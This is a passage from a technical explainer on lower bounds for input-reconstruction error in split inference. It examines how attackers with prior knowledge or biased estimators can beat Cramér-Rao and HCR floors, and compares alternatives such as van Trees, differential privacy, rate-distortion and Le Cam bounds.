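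Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggest that the bounds might be more useful for shallow models, such as logistic regression, though the Cramér-Rao bound is simpler to use there.

### Correct numbers that can mislead

In the journal version, Chaudhuri and colleagues add a warning that the greatest risk in promoting their approach is probably that people will overstate how well noise protects an input. Someone who saw the numerical floors for ResNet-18 or Swin-T without an accompanying picture might not realise that they are "largely vacuous", meaning correct but too small to offer any protection.

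This casts some doubt on their claim that variance is meaningful to virtually anyone. A user who hears that every reconstruction must contain some error may feel reassured, but has to know the scale of the pixels to realize that the error is too small to see. Pictures make this mistake less likely, but they would not help a user who looks at a grainy MNIST digit and doesn't know that an attacker can clean it up by rounding.

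As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published HCR bounds for larger image networks or for language models. Later research on leakage has used other measures. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) continues to use Fisher information. Bourne and Allison cite the 2024 paper but compute a different kind of bound, for training data.

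The nearest thing to a test on language is an earlier experiment by Maeng and colleagues, which used DistilBert, a small language model, to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. Their attack estimates the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model, then picks the word in the vocabulary whose list is closest. Picking the closest word removes small errors, as rounding does on MNIST. A lower bound on the error in those numbers would therefore protect the text only if the bound were large compared with the distances between the lists for different words.

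## Attackers who know what inputs look like

The lower bounds on error that Chaudhuri and colleagues computed apply only to a server whose estimates average out to the true photo, whatever that photo is. A server that rounds pixels, clips impossible values, smooths out noise or shifts its estimates towards typical photos does not meet this condition, and its error can be lower than the bounds.

### The case for assuming unbiasedness

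Unbiasedness rules out the use of outside information. In an extreme example from Chaudhuri and colleagues, an attacker who already knows every pixel can ignore the features and report the photo. They add in the journal version that their general analysis "in principle allows for adjusting the bounds to account for prior information", but that the full theory is well beyond the paper's scope.

The general HCR inequality depends on how the server's average estimate changes with the input, so the phone's owner would have to know how the server makes its estimates. No lower bound on the error for a single photo can cover every attacker, because an attacker who always guesses the same photo could happen to be right. A bound that covers all attackers has to be an average over many photos, so it isn't adapted to the actual photo, which Chaudhuri and colleagues count among the advantages of their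 method.

A server can get below the floor with much weaker knowledge than theirs. Suppose a pixel's value, measured from a typical grey, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 across photos, and the server receives it with added noise of standard deviation 1. The floor for an unbiased server is a mean squared error of 1. A server that uses the pixel's mean and standard deviation can multiply the noisy value by about 0.0025, which reduces the error to about 0.0025, or 400 times less. *Classical asymptotics in statistics*, a set of lecture notes, gives the exact lowest possible average error for this Gaussian case as s/(s + 1), where s is the variance of the input, here 0.0025.

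The noise still hides this pixel very well. Always answering 0 would give an error of 0.002500, and using the noisy value lowers it only to 0.002494. The server learns almost nothing from the noisy value, but the floor doesn't account for how much the server already knew.

With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the unbiased floor would be 0.000025, and the informed server would beat it by only 1 percent. Prior knowledge matters most when the floor is large compared with the normal variation among inputs, which is also when the floor seems to offer the most protection. The near-success on CIFAR-10 is therefore less encouraging. The reconstructed photos are covered in grain, but real photos are mostly smooth, so an attacker could run the reconstructions through ordinary noise-removal software.

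An attacker with no outside information can also gain from using a biased estimate. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein studied three or more unknown numbers, each observed with independent Gaussian noise of the same size. They showed that pulling all the observations towards an arbitrary fixed point, by an amount computed from the observations themselves, gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true numbers are. With 784 pixels like the one above, pulling towards 0 lowers the average error per pixel from 1 to about 0.005, and the server doesn't need to know how much the pixels vary. The gain is this large only because the true values lie near 0.

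### An attack that broke the floor

In 2023, Maeng and colleagues, including Chuan Guo, who also coauthored the 2024 paper, tested what happens to a lower bound on the error of unbiased estimators when the attacker has prior knowledge. They used the Cramér-Rao bound, which is practically the same as the HCR bound at the small perturbations in the 2024 tests.

Chaudhuri and colleagues began with artificial inputs, each made of 784 Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. They used a random linear map to turn each input into 10,000 features, then added noise to the features. Their unbiased attack searched for the input whose features were closest to the noisy ones, and its error matched the Cramér-Rao bound. Their informed attack also penalised improbable inputs. As the noise grew, the bound kept rising, but the informed attack's error levelled off near 0.0025 because the attack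 could always fall back on guessing.

They then repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a simple convolutional network to compute the features. The informed attacker was now a neural network trained to reconstruct images. It did worse than the unbiased attack when there was little noise but better when there was a lot, and its error then fell below the lower bound.

Maeng and colleagues replaced the Cramér-Rao bound with one based on the van Trees inequality, which covers biased and unbiased attackers alike:

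average squared error per input value ≥ 1 / (F + J).

F is the Fisher information that the noisy features carry about the input, averaged over input values and over photos. J measures the attacker's prior knowledge by how sharply the probability of an input changes as its values change. If the attacker knows nothing beforehand, J is zero and the formula reduces to a bound for unbiased estimates. For the single pixel above, F is 1 and J is 1/0.05², or 400, so the bound is 1/401, which is exactly the error of the best informed server.

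J is unknown for real photos, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it by score matching, a technique from research on image generators that learns how the log-probability of an image changes with each pixel. The technique requires probabilities that vary smoothly, so they first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images. The resulting bound held against both attacks, but strictly it applies to the noisy images rather than the originals. When they reduced this smoothing noise to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the bound failed, presumably because the estimate of J was too low. They advise treating the bound as a guideline rather than a guarantee when J is estimated. It can still help an engineer choose the amount of noise.

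### Floors derived from differential privacy

An error floor derived from differential privacy has the same weakness if it assumes an unbiased attacker. For values between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues' floor on the squared error is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), where ε is the parameter of Rényi differential privacy. An attacker who always guesses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so their squared error never exceeds 1/4. The floor is higher than 1/4 whenever ε is below 0.69. At ε = 0.1 it is 2.4, which corresponds to a typical error of about one and a half times the whole range.

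Bourne and Allison found the same problem in Guo and colleagues' experiments on images with 784 pixels. Guo and colleagues treated a mean squared error of 1 as perfect privacy. Their Fisher-information lower bounds on the error were above 1 for every training example, so every example counted as perfectly private. But an attacker who guessed mid-grey for every pixel would have had an error of at most 1/4.

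Guo and colleagues have a more general theorem that covers biased attackers. It multiplies the variance term by a factor that measures how strongly the attacker's average estimate responds to the true value, and adds the squared bias. If the attacker always guesses the same value, the factor is zero and only the squared bias remains. As with the general HCR inequality, applying the theorem requires knowing the attack.

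The problem lies in the conversion to an unbiased error, and differential privacy itself still limits what informed attackers can do. Suppose an attacker knows that a pixel is either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Let p and q be the probability densities of the released output in the two cases. The attacker's best estimate is the probability of white given the output, and its average squared error is

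½ ∫ pq/(p + q) dy ≥ 1 / (2(1 + e^ε)).

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because Rényi differential privacy of order 2 keeps ∫ q²/p dy below e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.24, just under the 0.25 that the attacker would get by guessing. The bound never exceeds 0.25, and it holds for every attacker, on average over the two cases.

### Fewer features and infinite floors

Prior knowledge can also weaken the protection gained by sending fewer features. Suppose two neighbouring pixels produce a single feature, x1 + x2. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the feature unchanged, so the HCR floor for each pixel is infinite. But an attacker who knows that neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal can estimate each one by halving the noisy feature. If the standard deviations are 0.04 for the difference between the pixels and 0.03 for the noise,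 the typical error is 0.025, or about six brightness steps out of 255.

The same thing can happen with a whole picture. A phone could shrink a 224 × 224 photo to 112 × 112 by averaging each block of four pixels, then send the small version with a little noise. The HCR floor would be infinite for every pixel of the original, and for every wave pattern except overall brightness, but anyone who received the small version could still see who was in the photo.

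When a phone sends fewer features, an attacker may be able to fill in the missing values from knowledge of other photos, so an infinite lower bound does not measure how much protection the phone gains.

### Bounds that cover every attacker

Bourne and Allison's bound, published in October 2026, accounts for an attacker who knows exactly how likely every possible input is. It applies to the examples used to train a model, not to photos later given to it. The model is trained with DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds noise to the step. The attacker sees the model's parameters after every step and knows every training example except the one under attack.

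They combine two quantities. One is an upper limit on how many bits training reveals about an example, which they compute from the amount of noise and how often training uses each example. The other is the entropy of the data, meaning how unpredictable an example is to someone who knows the whole population. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about lossy compression, then gives the smallest average error any attacker can reach with that many bits.

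Chaudhuri and colleagues report this error as a fraction of the error from the best guess without the model, which for pixels is the average image. A fraction of 1 means the model doesn't help the attacker. On CelebA, which contains photos of celebrities' faces, the guaranteed fraction was 0.513 at ε = 16, a level that privacy researchers usually consider weak. It was 0.588 when they measured error with LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a neural network to approximate human judgement. The trained model was 96.1 percent accurate, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. At ε = 8, the fraction for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image collections.

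These figures are easier to interpret than a lower bound on the error of unbiased estimators, because they are fractions of the error from guessing and so can't exceed that error. Bourne and Allison also handle the estimation of prior knowledge better than Maeng and colleagues do. They compute a lower limit on the entropy with 95 percent confidence, and their estimator tends to be conservative.

But the guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's photos much more accurately. It is also loose, because Bourne and Allison handle large images by dividing them into small blocks and assuming that the attacker could use all the leaked bits on each block. This accounts for a gap of 0.10 to 0.33 in the reported fraction.

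Their framework could be applied to the leakage from a phone's noisy features instead of the leakage from training. The result would probably be weaker, since DP-SGD mixes each example with many others, while a phone sends the features of one photo.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, use a similar argument for split inference itself. They allow the attacker full knowledge of the phone's part of the network and of the data, and show that

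average squared error per input value ≥ exp(2H(x|y)/d) / (2πe),

where d is the number of input values and H(x|y) is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the input x after seeing the noisy features y. This uncertainty equals the entropy of the inputs minus the information in the noisy features. Xia and colleagues estimate the information by assuming that the features form clusters, each with a Gaussian distribution. They then train the network to keep it low. Adding this step to existing defences improved resistance to reconstruction by an average of 12.9 to 48.2 percent.

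The Gaussian assumption errs on the safe side. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so the formula overstates the leakage for clusters of any other shape. Estimating the covariance from a limited number of photos is riskier, because it tends to understate the leakage. Xia and colleagues also treat the entropy of the inputs as an unknown constant. They can still compare two versions of a network on the same data, but they can't give a phone's owner an actual minimum error without knowing that constant.

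*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* also uses entropy, but it again assumes unbiased attackers "for simplicity" in its measure, FSInfo, and refers readers to score matching for biased ones. Extending FSInfo to biased attackers may not be so easy, because the paper defines leakage as the attacker's certainty, meaning how little the reconstruction varies for a given input. If an attacker always answers 0.5, the reconstruction never varies, so the leakage is infinite by this definition even though the attacker never looked at the features.

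Deng, Lu and Duan later used FSInfo to set the noise in a complete defence, *InfoDecom* (2026). It first removes the parts of an image that people rely on most to recognise it, then trains the network to discard more, and finally adds noise. The paper allows the attacker to have a dataset similar to the private one. But the formula for the noise rests on the Cramér-Rao bound, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses that dataset to make biased estimates. The formula also contains a determinant that is zero whenever there are fewer features than inputs, so it would prescribe no noise for the shrunken photo above.

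### A Bayesian version of the HCR bound

The closest repair to the 2024 method is the Bayesian HCR bound, which the lecture notes derive for a single unknown number. The same steps work for a photo. Let π(x) be the probability density of photo x, and let E be an average over photos. For any perturbation h,

average squared error in x_k ≥ h_k² / (E[(π(x + h)/π(x))² · exp(‖z‖²/σ²)] − 1).

The only new part is the ratio π(x + h)/π(x), which compares the likelihood of the changed photo with that of the original. A perturbation that barely changes the features no longer gives a high floor if it turns ordinary photos into implausible ones. For the two neighbouring pixels, if their difference is Gaussian and their overall brightness could be anything, the floor drops from infinity to a typical error of 0.025, exactly the error the attacker achieves by halving the feature. As h approaches zero, the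 formula becomes the van Trees bound.

Applying the formula to real photos would be difficult. Someone would have to estimate π, and the phone would have to use a single h for all photos instead of searching for the best perturbation for each one. The formula also requires that π(x) be positive wherever π(x + h) is. This requirement fails because pixel brightness has hard limits, and adding the same h to every photo always pushes some of them past those limits. Anthony Weiss and Ehud Weinstein published a related bound in 1985 that avoids this condition but still requires knowing π.

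A cruder option is to compare just two photos, as in the black-or-white example. The lecture notes call this Le Cam's method. If the attacker knows that the photo is either x or x + h, with equal probability, then

average squared error in x_k ≥ h_k² / (2(1 + exp(‖z‖²/σ²))).

This bound covers every attacker and uses only quantities that Chaudhuri and colleagues already compute. When the features barely change, the floor on the typical error is about h_k/2, half the difference between the two photos. For the smallest feature changes in the 2024 tests, 1/1000 of σ, the floor for unbiased estimates is 1,000 times h_k, which is 2,000 times as high as the floor for all attackers. To give a useful guarantee against informed attackers, the phone would need to find a second plausible photo that looks clearly different from the first but has nearly the same features.
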